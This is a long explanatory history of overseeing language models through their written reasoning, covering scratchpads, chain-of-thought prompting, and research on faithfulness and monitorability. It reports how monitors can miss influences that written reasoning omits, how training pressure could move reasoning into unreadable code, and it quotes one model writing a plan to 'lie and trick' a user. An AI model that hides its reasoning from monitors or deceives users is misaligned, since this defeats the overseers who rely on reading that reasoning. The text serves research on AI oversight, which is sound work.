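# From scratchpads to reasoning models: the history of overseeing AI through its written reasoning

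## How a language model reasons in text

Chain-of-thought oversight is the practice of supervising an AI system by reading the reasoning it writes on the way to an answer. These systems are large language models, programs that compute which text is likely to follow the text they have received. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers found that these models solve more hard problems when they first write out intermediate steps. The aim was better answers, but because the steps were in ordinary language, safety researchers have hoped since 2022 that a person or a second model could read them and catch a model that cheats or prepares to do something its developers would forbid. The results have been mixed, including a reported decline in late 2026 in how well monitors can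 oversee OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in this way. This section explains roughly how a model produces its written reasoning and why it needs to write anything down.

### Tokens, layers and passes

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. This can make arithmetic awkward, since a long number may be one token or several. In *Show Your Work*, an early study of models that write down intermediate results, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) therefore put spaces between the digits of their sums so that each digit became its own token.

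The program turns every token into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, each layer computes a new list for each token from the previous layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it. The program uses the last token's list from the top layer to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the text and starts again from the first layer. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass, and a page of output takes several hundred.

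Designers fix the number of layers when they build a model, which limits how many dependent steps it can compute before it produces a token. A step that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a longer question does not raise this limit, because the model processes the extra positions side by side, which makes the computation wider but no deeper. Designers could add layers, but Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, points out that extra layers add the same amount of computation to every pass, whether the problem is easy or hard.

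Some multi-step reasoning does fit inside a single pass. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens inside the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku when someone asks it for the capital of the state where Dallas is. Internal patterns representing "Dallas is in Texas" appear first and connect to a separate pattern for Austin as the capital of Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step.

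*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that, without writing out their reasoning, models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B failed to combine two invented facts they had been trained on, but could often combine an invented fact with one from their earlier training. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff blocked models from writing any reasoning and found that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model from OpenAI, answers about half of the questions that take people roughly three minutes. They estimate that this time horizon doubles about every year, with a wide margin of error (167 to 691 days).

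Beyond that range, writing helps, and a small sum shows how. Nye and colleagues use 29 + 57 as their worked example. In the schoolbook method the tens column has to wait for the carry from the units column, and a model that writes its steps down can proceed like this:

| Text so far | What the next passes work out | What they add to the text |
|---|---|---|
| 29 + 57 | 9 + 7 = 16 | 6, carry 1 |
| 29 + 57; 6, carry 1 | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8 | 8, carry 0 |
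| 29 + 57; 6, carry 1; 8, carry 0 | nothing left to add | 86 |

The model may have worked out the carried 1 in the first row near the top of the stack, with few layers left in which to use it. Once the 1 is on the page, the next pass takes it in at the bottom layer and can use it in every layer above. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare the text to working memory, since writing a token is the only way for a Transformer to get information from a later layer back to an earlier one. A token can hold a partial sum or, as *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) adds, a loop counter. A hundred written tokens give the model a hundred passes in sequence, each able to build on the last. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that this lets a model of fixed depth solve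 problems it otherwise could not.

A present-day model can add two-digit numbers without writing out the steps, so the sum only illustrates what happens in longer problems, where models depend heavily on the written text. He et al. erased the reasoning of open models (models whose weights anyone can download) before the models answered questions from two sets of competition mathematics, and accuracy fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing everything.

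Text is the bottleneck only in the standard design. Experimental models, such as the one in *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026), pass their internal numbers directly to the next step. This is called latent reasoning, and it leaves nothing to read. Researchers now use the term opaque serial depth for the longest run of dependent computation a model can perform without passing through readable text. The argument about depth also doesn't require the written tokens to make sense to a person, since a private code would serve as working memory just as well. If the steps come out in readable English, the reason must be how the model learned to write them.

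### Where the written steps come from

The simplest way to get a language model to write out its reasoning is to prompt it. The user puts a few worked examples before the question, or just an instruction to go step by step, and the model continues in the same manner. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts. The reasoning is in readable English because the model learns, in the first stage of training, to predict enormous quantities of text that people wrote, including many explanations of their working.

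Fine-tuning on worked examples changes the model's weights. Developers collect problems with the steps written out, by hand or by a program, and train the model further until it produces similar steps on new problems. Nye and colleagues tried both prompting and fine-tuning on evaluating polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. With four examples in the prompt, a large model got 8.8% right when it had to answer directly and 20.1% when it first wrote out each term. A much smaller, fine-tuned model got 31.8% right when answering directly and 50.7% when writing out the terms. Writing out the terms helped with both methods, but the results don't allow a fair comparison between prompting and fine-tuning because the models differed in size.

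With either method, the model imitates the kind of steps that people have written or laid out. In reinforcement learning, the model instead attempts a problem many times, writing its own steps without an example to copy. A program scores the result of each attempt, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running tests on a piece of code. Training then adjusts the weights so that the tokens in high-scoring attempts become more probable. A model trained this way at length, which therefore writes a long chain of thought before it answers, is called a reasoning model.

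In its pure form, this training rewards only a final answer that passes the check. The model gets no extra reward for clear or candid reasoning, so a careful derivation scores the same as a muddled one that ends in the right number. A trick that passes the check is rewarded too. Developers can also score the reasoning itself, for example for its length or style, and much of the later dispute is about what happens when they do.

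Reinforcement learning that scores only the answer both helps and hinders an overseer, as Korbak and colleagues explain. When an ordinary model is prompted to reason, its steps are under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else it writes, which makes them less trustworthy as evidence. Scoring only the answer doesn't put that pressure on the reasoning, so the text may contain things that training would penalise in an answer, such as an intention to cheat. But nothing in the reward keeps the text in plain English either. It stays in plain English mostly because of what the model learned in the first stage of training, and it is hard to say in advance how much reinforcement learning it would take to change that.

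### Faithful, legible, monitorable

People who ask whether they can trust written reasoning may be asking about its legibility, its faithfulness or its monitorability, and much confusion in this field comes from using evidence about one to answer a question about another. Legibility is how easily a reader can understand the text. Faithfulness is how far the text reflects what determined the answer. Monitorability is how well a human or machine monitor can use the text to identify something about the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated.

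A toy case in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, shows how the three differ. A model is given a mathematics problem that is too hard for it, along with the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model tries the problem and fails. It then writes that in a dream it was supposed to multiply 8 by 2, which makes 16, wonders a little later what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. Every sentence is legible, but the account is unfaithful because the number came from the clue and there was no dream. Even so, a monitor that doesn't know about the clue can see that the arithmetic is unrelated to the original problem and conclude that the answer came from somewhere else.

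METR then ran the experiment with real models. It gave o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the problem and another model's written reasoning and answer, but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether the other model had used one. The o3 model caught 99.3% of the cases of clue use and wrongly flagged just under 4% of the cases without it. The result is encouraging, but METR cautioned that its prompts pushed the models to use the clues, which may have led them to mention the clues more than they otherwise would.

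Readable text can misstate the cause of an answer outside toy cases too. Anthropic's researchers also found that when Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing anything down, it uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out the last digit exactly. When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. It gave this explanation after answering, so the text was not strictly a chain of thought, but it was not an accurate record of the computation either.

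Finding this out took specialised tools, which reach only part of what goes on inside a model. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can yet measure faithfulness directly, because there is no way to read the internal computation as reasoning. They instead measure two properties that can be checked from the text alone, legibility and coverage, where coverage means that the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the same answer. On hard problems that the models had solved, an automatic grader gave five reasoning models from that year average scores above 97% for legibility and above 95% for coverage. Emmons and colleagues caution that these scores are for models with no reason to hide anything.

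Written reasoning can also reveal a plan when it is far from complete. In one of their examples, a model whose goal is to control a user's computer writes "so I will lie and trick them into doing so". A monitor that reads this clause can flag the plan, no matter how much of the model's remaining computation is missing from the text.

Researchers disagree about faithfulness partly because they disagree about how much a chain of thought should be expected to reveal. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought (244 of 1,000) treat them as a way of interpreting the model, and warns against doing so. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that many findings of unfaithfulness rest on a single test, in which researchers plant a hint, see the answer change, and count the reasoning as unfaithful if it does not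 mention the hint. It argues that leaving something out is different from misstating it, and that no step-by-step account could include everything a network computes. That seems right, but what the text leaves out still matters a great deal to an overseer.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, describe a case where the omission is serious. They had open models diagnose patients, and looked only at correct diagnoses that the model could not have reached without writing. By comparing answers with and without a given fact about the patient, they calculated that the patient's sex had influenced at least 19% of these diagnoses, and one clinical attribute at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never acknowledged either influence. They suggest that a model may need the text for one step, such as converting laboratory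 values into familiar units, while another factor affects the answer within a single pass, without appearing in the text. So even when a model needs its written reasoning, that reasoning may not mention what the monitor is looking for.

Even with all the relevant material, a monitor has to be able to judge it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a jury of three OpenAI models to assess another model's analyses of security flaws in code. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched them 53% of the time. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted an explanation of a memory error that human reviewers rejected as technically impossible. The sample of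 59 cases is too small to put much weight on the exact gap, but monitorability clearly depends on the monitor as well as the text.

Models write out their reasoning because it helps them get answers right. The central question in this history is a separate one, whether an overseer can also learn from that text what the model is doing.

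## Written rationales and scratchpads, 2017 to 2021

The practice of writing out steps before an answer began with algebra problems. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Ling, Yogatama and colleagues trained a neural network to produce a rationale, a worked solution in words and formulas, before choosing one of five multiple-choice options. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which gave the later technique its name, Wei and colleagues credit Ling's group with pioneering the idea.

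The rationales were mainly a training aid. The network had to find a sequence of arithmetic operations that led from a question to its answer, and with only the question and answer to go on, there were far too many possible sequences. A worked solution supplies intermediate numbers, each only a step or so from the last, and the search failed without them. The network wrote its rationale by issuing small instructions, most of which wrote a word, though some did arithmetic. In a problem about the chance of drawing two kings from a pack of cards, one instruction reads the 52 in the question, another computes that 52 cards make 1,326 possible pairs, and a third writes that number into the rationale.

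The group collected more than 100,000 problems. About a third came from exam-practice material, and crowdworkers wrote the rest on the same pattern. The network chose the right option on 36.4% of the test problems. Ordinary text-generating networks trained on the same rationales did no better than guessing, which gives 20%. The simplest of them often wrote little more than "Answer should be D". Most of the problems the successful network solved took only one or two operations, such as working out how many ten-slice cakes make 120 slices.

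Most systems that explained their answers at the time gave the answer first and then generated a plausible justification. This network wrote the rationale first, so Ling and colleagues called the rationale "a more faithful representation of the steps used in computing the answer". The order alone can't establish that, since the network could still draw on the question when it picked an option. But unlike a language model's chain of thought, the rationale had an accompanying list of instructions that showed where the 1,326 came from.

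### Right for the right reasons

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) wanted explanations because they worried that models could reach correct answers through shortcuts. They cited a program that distinguished Christian documents from atheist ones with 94% accuracy, largely by using words in the message headers such as "Posting" and "Host".

Their own task was to label pairs of sentences. Given "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", a model should label the second a contradiction of the first. The other labels are entailment, when the first sentence implies the second, and neutral. Other researchers had found that a network could get 67% of these labels right without seeing the first sentence, because words like "nobody" tend to signal a contradiction. Camburu's group paid crowdworkers to write explanations for a standard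 collection of 570,000 pairs, then repeated the test. A network that saw only the second sentence got 66 of 100 labels right but fewer than 7 of 100 explanations, so explanations were much harder to get right from such cues alone.

The group then compared two ways of producing explanations. In predict-and-explain, a network chose a label and wrote an explanation for it. Its labels were right 83.96% of the time, but only 34.68% of its explanations were correct in a sample the researchers graded by hand. In explain-then-predict, one network wrote an explanation and a separate network chose the label from that explanation alone. The best version got about 81.7% of labels and 64.27% of explanations right. Some of the improvement in explanations came from a better network design, without which 49.8% were correct. The group had also tuned predict-and-explain only for the accuracy of its labels.

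Camburu and colleagues concluded that they had lost a little accuracy but could be more confident that a correct label was correct "for the right reasons". They were partly right. The labelling network received only the explanation as input, so the explanation did determine the label, which is a stronger guarantee than anyone has for a modern chain of thought. But the guarantee doesn't cover the network that wrote the explanation, which could have relied on the word "nobody" and produced a sentence that sounds like an explanation of a contradiction. The phrasing did indicate the label, since a network could recover it from the explanation alone 96.83% of the time. A retrospective by the Stanford AI Lab nonetheless traces the idea of monitoring a chain of thought to these two papers, and in particular to this claim about right reasons.

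### GPT-3 and grade-school maths

Both groups had to train their networks on explanations written by people. In 2020, users of GPT-3, a much larger language model from OpenAI, found that they could get it to write out steps just by steering the conversation. Some played AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3, and shared their results on the anonymous message board 4chan. The writer Gwern has catalogued these finds in the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*. In one screenshot, a player gets the model to do arithmetic through a scene with Lilly, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*. Another user found it helpful to have GPT-3 add an internal monologue in parentheses. In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020), Zachary Robertson described getting the model to sum a list by recursion, reducing the sum to smaller sums. He called the idea unoriginal and the method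 slow.

The journalist Alex Reisner argued in *The Atlantic* in April 2026 that AI companies' claims about reasoning rest on a trick they copied from these gamers. The players deserve credit for showing early on that a general-purpose model could work in steps without special training. But models had already been writing rationales before answers for three years, and a screenshot of a success doesn't show how often the trick failed.

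By February 2021 the trick had appeared in the research literature. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, called it serializing reasoning and described giving GPT-3 "scratch space". They thought the model had already learned many procedures for working through a problem, and the prompt only had to signal that the task called for one. They also warned that a model that adds to its own prompt may drift off task.

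In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI went back to training, with better data. They had people write 8,500 grade-school math problems that take two to eight steps, with solutions in everyday language. They preferred this to bare equations partly because they expected it to shed light on language models' "internal monologues" and to be easier for people to interpret. A version of GPT-3 with six billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when fine-tuned on the written solutions, and 5.2% when fine-tuned to give only the final answer. Because the models made so many arithmetic mistakes, the group had a calculator fill in the results in the written solutions.

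"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" mainly proposed using a verifier, a second model that reads a solution and estimates the probability that it is correct. The first model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the verifier picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. This helped about as much as making the model thirty times larger. According to OpenAI's summary, the system scored 55% on problems where a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

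A verifier is a model that reads another model's reasoning, so some of Cobbe and colleagues' findings are also relevant to oversight. They labelled the training solutions by final answer only, so a solution that reached the right number through flawed reasoning counted as correct. Small verifiers did well at judging solutions from much larger models, which suggested to Cobbe and colleagues that the verifier often relied on rough cues instead of checking the steps. Accuracy began to fall when the verifier had more than 400 solutions to choose from, apparently because a large enough pool contains wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

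Their forecast for models without a verifier did not hold. They had estimated, by what they admitted was a naive extrapolation, that a fine-tuned model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters, over 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported that a model with 1.3 billion parameters solved 68.2% of them, and 81.5% with a verifier. That model was trained on a large set of synthetic problems with solutions written in Python.

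### The scratchpad

In November 2021, a month after the verifier paper, Nye and colleagues proposed an explanation for why language models needed the steps. GPT-3 struggled to add numbers of more than three digits, and models that could write a working program often could not predict what it would return. The researchers attributed this at least partly to models having to answer in a single forward pass, which allows no more computation for a hard problem than for an easy one. Other researchers had designed networks whose computation time could vary. Nye's group kept the network unchanged and instead changed the task, letting the model write as many intermediate tokens as it needed into what they called a scratchpad.

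They specified the exact form of those tokens. For 29 + 57, the training example contains the lines below, between markers that open and close the scratchpad. C stands for the carry.

| Line in the scratchpad | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0` | Both numbers are still to be added, with nothing carried |
| `2 + 5 , 6 C: 1` | 9 + 7 = 16, so write 6 and carry 1 |
| `, 8 6 C: 0` | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, so write 8 and carry nothing |
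| `0 8 6` | The digits of the sum, with the last carry in front |

The answer, `8 6`, follows the closing marker. During training, the model learns to predict all of this text. During testing, it receives only the addition problem and has to write the scratchpad and the answer.

The group trained models of various sizes, up to a billion parameters, on numbers of one to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models with a scratchpad could do the additions, while those without one failed even at the largest size. On numbers of nine and ten digits, longer than any in training, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved steadily with size. To test whether the scratchpad models had simply learned more from training examples that contained more information, the group trained scratchpad models further to answer directly. These did no better than models that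 had never seen a scratchpad, which suggests that a model has to write the steps at the time it answers.

The gains on polynomials described earlier came from a coarser scratchpad with one line per term, so the model still had to work out −7x² in one step.

Addition and polynomials both needed a scratchpad format designed by hand. Computer programs did not, because a computer can record the steps of any program by running it. The group used this record, called a trace, as the scratchpad. It shows each line of code as it runs and the value of every variable afterward. For a function that doubles its input twice, starting from 6, the trace shows the value going to 12 and then 24 while a counter falls from 2 to 0.

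On small artificial programs of this kind, a fine-tuned model with 137 billion parameters predicted the result 20% of the time directly and 41.5% of the time with a trace. With three examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, the figures were 11% and 26.5%. The 26.5% depends on lenient marking, because the model kept using the variable's old name in the last line, where the format called for "output". Under strict marking, it scored about zero.

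Programs written by people were harder, and at first the model did worse on them with a scratchpad than without one. Each task had three test inputs, and the model had to get all three right to solve it.

| Training data | Tasks solved directly | Tasks solved with a trace | Single inputs with the right result after a trace | Single inputs with every step of the trace right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
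| 374 tasks | 10.3% | 5.1% | 24.6% | 6.7% |
| The same, plus 17,000 programs that the model wrote | 5.1% | 17.3% | 35.5% | 26.8% |
| The same, plus two large outside collections of code | not tested | 26.6% | 46.0% | 41.9% |

The scratchpad's loss with 374 tasks was less clear than it looks, since the scratchpad got 24.6% of individual inputs right and the direct method got 22.0%. To fix this, the group created more traces by having the model write its own programs and running them. Even a program that failed its task gave a valid trace to learn from. The same extra programs made the direct method worse. The last row is harder to interpret because the group did not try the direct method with the outside collections.

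The two right-hand columns matter more for oversight than the group's discussion suggests. With the least training data, nearly three-quarters of the correct answers followed a trace that contained an error, compared with fewer than a tenth with the most data. Some of these errors may have been trivial, but a correct answer was poor evidence of correct steps until the model had become fairly good at writing them.

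### Reading for mistakes

Nye and colleagues expected four advantages from a scratchpad. As described above, it lets the amount of computation grow with the problem and gives the model a place to keep intermediate results. It should also make small errors less likely to build up, because the model has to output a specific token at each step, much as rounding to a whole digit removes a slight inaccuracy. Finally, researchers can read the scratchpad to find common errors and then revise its format.

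Only the last of these concerns oversight, and the group was thinking of debugging. They reported that it had been useful in their own work, and reading the traces does reveal faults like the misnamed variable. They did not consider that a model might write one thing and do another, and they had little reason to, since the models struggled to follow a short loop.

The trainers could also read these traces more easily than later overseers could read a model's reasoning. They had decided that "C: 1" would mean a carried one, and they could check any trace against the correct one by running the program. When a model composes its own steps for a problem with no known solution, overseers can't set the meaning of each step in advance or check the steps against a correct trace.

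The group already wanted to give up this control over the format. Their "clear next step" was for models to learn to use the scratchpad without direct supervision, through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and gives a larger reward for using fewer tokens. Trainers would then no longer specify what the text should contain, and a model could get a larger reward by writing in its own shorthand.

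## Chain-of-thought prompting, 2022

Two months after the scratchpad paper, a group at Google did away with both its special format and its training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which appeared in January 2022, Wei and colleagues simply put a few worked examples in front of the question they wanted a model to answer. They wrote the working in ordinary sentences and called it a chain of thought. Here is one of their examples, shortened, next to the usual kind of prompt:

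| | Usual prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have now? | The same |
| Example answer | 11 | He started with 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11, so 11 |
| New question | A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. How many does it have? | The same |
| Model's answer | 27 | 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, so 9 |

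The full prompt had eight such examples. The group did not refine them by trial and error, and used the same eight for four of its five collections of maths problems.

### Large models and small ones

One of those collections was GSM8K, the grade-school problems that OpenAI had published the year before. These are the percentages that models of different sizes solved (the sizes for GPT-3 are the group's presumption):

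| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM (Google) | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

With only eight examples in its prompt, the largest PaLM narrowly beat the 55% that OpenAI had reached by fine-tuning GPT-3 on thousands of examples and adding a verifier. PaLM was also three times the size of GPT-3, so the prompting method alone doesn't explain the result.

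The gains were largest on problems with several steps. On problems that take a single operation, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without a chain of thought, and GPT-3 did slightly worse with one. Results outside maths were mixed. PaLM improved from 80.5% to 95.4% at judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible, while GPT-3 fell from 79.5% to 73.5% on a set of commonsense questions. The Stanford AI Lab retrospective cites a 2024 meta-analysis which found that models up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly did not benefit from a chain of thought outside maths, logic and coding.

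Chain-of-thought prompting made most models with fewer than ten billion parameters perform worse. They wrote fluent but illogical steps, and some never arrived at an answer. They struggled even when they only had to repeat the steps of the examples with new names. When asked to join the last letters of a first name and a surname, the smallest PaLM model succeeded less than a fifth of the time, while the largest almost always succeeded.

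Wei and colleagues put the threshold at around 100 billion parameters. The figure is rough because chain-of-thought prompting had already tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion, and the group noted that larger models are often trained more as well. The threshold has since fallen, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to fine-tuning on chains of thought and to distillation, in which a small model learns from the reasoning of a large one.

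### Equations, dots and late reasoning

To find out why the method worked, the group varied what the model wrote. These tests used the largest LaMDA model, which solved 6.5% of GSM8K problems when it wrote only the answer and 14.3% when it wrote a chain of thought.

In one variation, the model wrote only an equation before its answer, and solved 5.4% of the problems. In a typical failure, the problem described a ping-pong player who scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. The model wrote (4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6, which confuses minutes with points. With a chain of thought, it calculated 5 points for the second period and added them to the first 4. Equations alone did help on collections of shorter problems, where they are easy to get from the question. So the words seem to matter most when the model has to work out what to calculate.

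In another test, the model wrote a row of dots, one for each character in the equation. If the extra forward passes were enough, the dots should have helped, but the model solved only 6.4% of the problems. The group concluded that expressing the steps in language has some use. I think the test supports less than that, because an equation is much shorter than a chain of thought and the model had never learned to use dots. It does show that filler didn't help a model without such training.

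The last variation put the reasoning after the answer, and the model solved 6.1% of the problems. The prompt still contained all eight chains of thought, so if they worked only by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, they should have helped here too. On the task of joining last letters, the score fell from 77.5% to zero. This is the group's best evidence that the model uses the text it has written, since text written after the answer can't affect the answer.

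*Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) found something similar in a diffusion language model, which can fill in the words of a text in any order. On 247 GSM8K questions, the model got 45.7% right when answering directly and 72.9% when told to go step by step. It got 85.4% when it also had to complete the text in blocks from left to right, which prevented it from settling the answer long before the reasoning.

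The examples do not always have to be correct. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites studies in which models reached right answers after seeing examples with invalid reasoning, as long as the prompt kept a coherent structure. This is compatible with the results above, because the examples may mainly show the model what kind of text to write, while the steps it then writes for the new question help it reach the answer.

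### One sentence, or forty attempts

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that chain-of-thought prompting could work without examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to get a final number. The accuracy of one version of GPT-3 rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Prompts with eight worked examples still did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%.

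The wording mattered. Kojima and colleagues compared 16 phrases on MultiArith:

| Phrase | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |

The third phrase came from Reynolds and McDonell, who had proposed it in 2021 without measuring its effect. Like worked examples, it was of little use to small models, and it did not improve scores on commonsense questions. But it worked on enough kinds of problem to support Reynolds and McDonell's view that a large model needed only a cue.

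Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, improved on the original prompt in another way. A model normally wrote one chain of thought, choosing the most probable token each time. They had it choose tokens partly at random to produce 40 different chains for the same question, then took the most common final answer. They reasoned that several correct chains can lead to the right answer, while mistaken chains tend to reach different answers. On GSM8K, this raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

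The method needs no second model to judge the solutions, but it works only where answers come from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, because it relies on counting matching answers. Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to chains to which the model assigned higher probability. This did no better than a plain vote, which they took to mean that the model could not distinguish well between correct and incorrect solutions.

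Self-consistency makes answers more accurate without anyone reading the reasoning. The program uses only the last line of each chain. An overseer who wants to know why the system gave its final answer may have to read dozens of different accounts.

### The interpretable window

Wei and colleagues listed four attractions of their method, one of which anticipates the later interest in oversight. They called a chain of thought "an interpretable window" on the model's behaviour, which could hint at how the model got its answer and help people find the step where it went wrong. In the same sentence, they added that "fully characterizing a model's computations that support an answer remains an open question". In an appendix, they contrasted their aim with that of earlier research on explanations and called interpretability "just a side effect".

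"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" shows that a model's written reasoning is useful for finding its mistakes. The researchers read 45 wrong solutions by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and sorted them into 20 misunderstandings of the question, 18 missing steps and 7 other errors. The largest PaLM got many of the same problems right.

Wei and colleagues had less evidence about how the model reached its answers. The experiment with late reasoning shows that the chain as a whole affects the answer, but not which sentences matter or whether something outside the text matters more. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated how much each step affected the expected result for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Usually at least one step made a lasting difference. When the question included a cue to the answer, the model still wrote out its reasoning, but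 usually none of the steps made a difference. Someone reading the chain of thought in such a case would see steps that had little to do with the result. Wei and colleagues were therefore right to include their caveat and to use "suggesting" and "might" when they described the window.

### Easier to read, harder to check

Unlike scratchpads, the examples for chain-of-thought prompting had no set format, and their writers just wrote down the steps that led to the answer. Three co-authors of the paper each wrote a set in their own style, and LaMDA solved 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% of GSM8K problems with them. Kojima and colleagues' sentence worked without any examples. Anyone who can read English can follow the resulting reasoning without a key to the notation.

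But a chain of thought is harder to check than a program's trace. Wei's group tried correcting the sums with a calculator, but that can't check whether they are the right sums to do. So the group read 50 solutions in which LaMDA had reached the right answer, and judged the logic and maths sound in nearly all of them. One exception was a problem about 36 penguins, of which a third go swimming and another third go to eat. The model worked out 12 for each group and then, without subtracting anything, gave 12 as the number left, which happened to be correct.

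Even on problems this simple, reading the solutions took judgement. One solution that the group counted as correct, about the windows in two houses, gives the number in each house as 6, 8 and 12 at different points, then adds 12 and 8 to get the right total of 20. A reader can see that "in each house" should sometimes have been "in both houses" and may forgive the slip, but a program comparing the steps with a correct trace would mark them wrong. The group's own count is also inconsistent. The main text reports two solutions that were right by coincidence, and the appendix reports one. The acknowledgements thank a reader for finding a mistake in an earlier version of this manual analysis.

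The high rate of sound reasoning may also be partly due to the type of question. It is hard to reach the right number by accident, and the group warned that models were much more likely to reach a right answer through wrong reasoning when there were only a few options. Reasoning that is easy to follow and hard to fault can also lead to an answer that is marked wrong. Kojima and colleagues give the example of a question about where one is likely to find a well-used toy car. The model reasoned that the car would be in a child's room, that a child's room is in a house, and that the answer was therefore "house", but the answer marked as correct was "child's room".

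### What the prompt still adds

Reasoning models now write a chain of thought without being asked, so prompting them for one adds little. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested "Think step by step" on 198 PhD-level science questions, asking each one 25 times. Average scores rose by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, both reasoning models from OpenAI, and fell by 3.3% for Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. Answers took 20 to 80% longer with the prompt than without it.

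Worked examples can lower a model's accuracy. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* that Mathstral, a small model tuned for mathematics, solved 83.8% of GSM8K when given only the question and at most 74.2% with human-written examples. They suggest that imitating someone else's style distracts the model from the problem. Adding "Let's think step by step" instead of examples raised the score to 86.1%. The same sentence raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, from 67.3% to 81.4%. In 2022, chains of thought mostly lowered accuracy in models of that size.

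Asking a model to show its steps still has a large effect when its built-in reasoning is off. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, solved 39.4% of problems from the HMMT mathematics competition with built-in reasoning off, and 60.6% when also asked for visible steps. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models often keep reasoning in their visible answers after users switch built-in reasoning off, especially on open-ended questions.

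More detailed instructions can change what a model writes more than how well it performs the task. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested nine models on planning experiments to identify an unknown mechanism, with and without instructions to reason in four explicit steps. All nine scored higher on the quality of their written predictions with the instructions, but the study did not establish that they identified the mechanism more often.

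## Proposals to oversee a model by its written reasoning, 2018 to 2023

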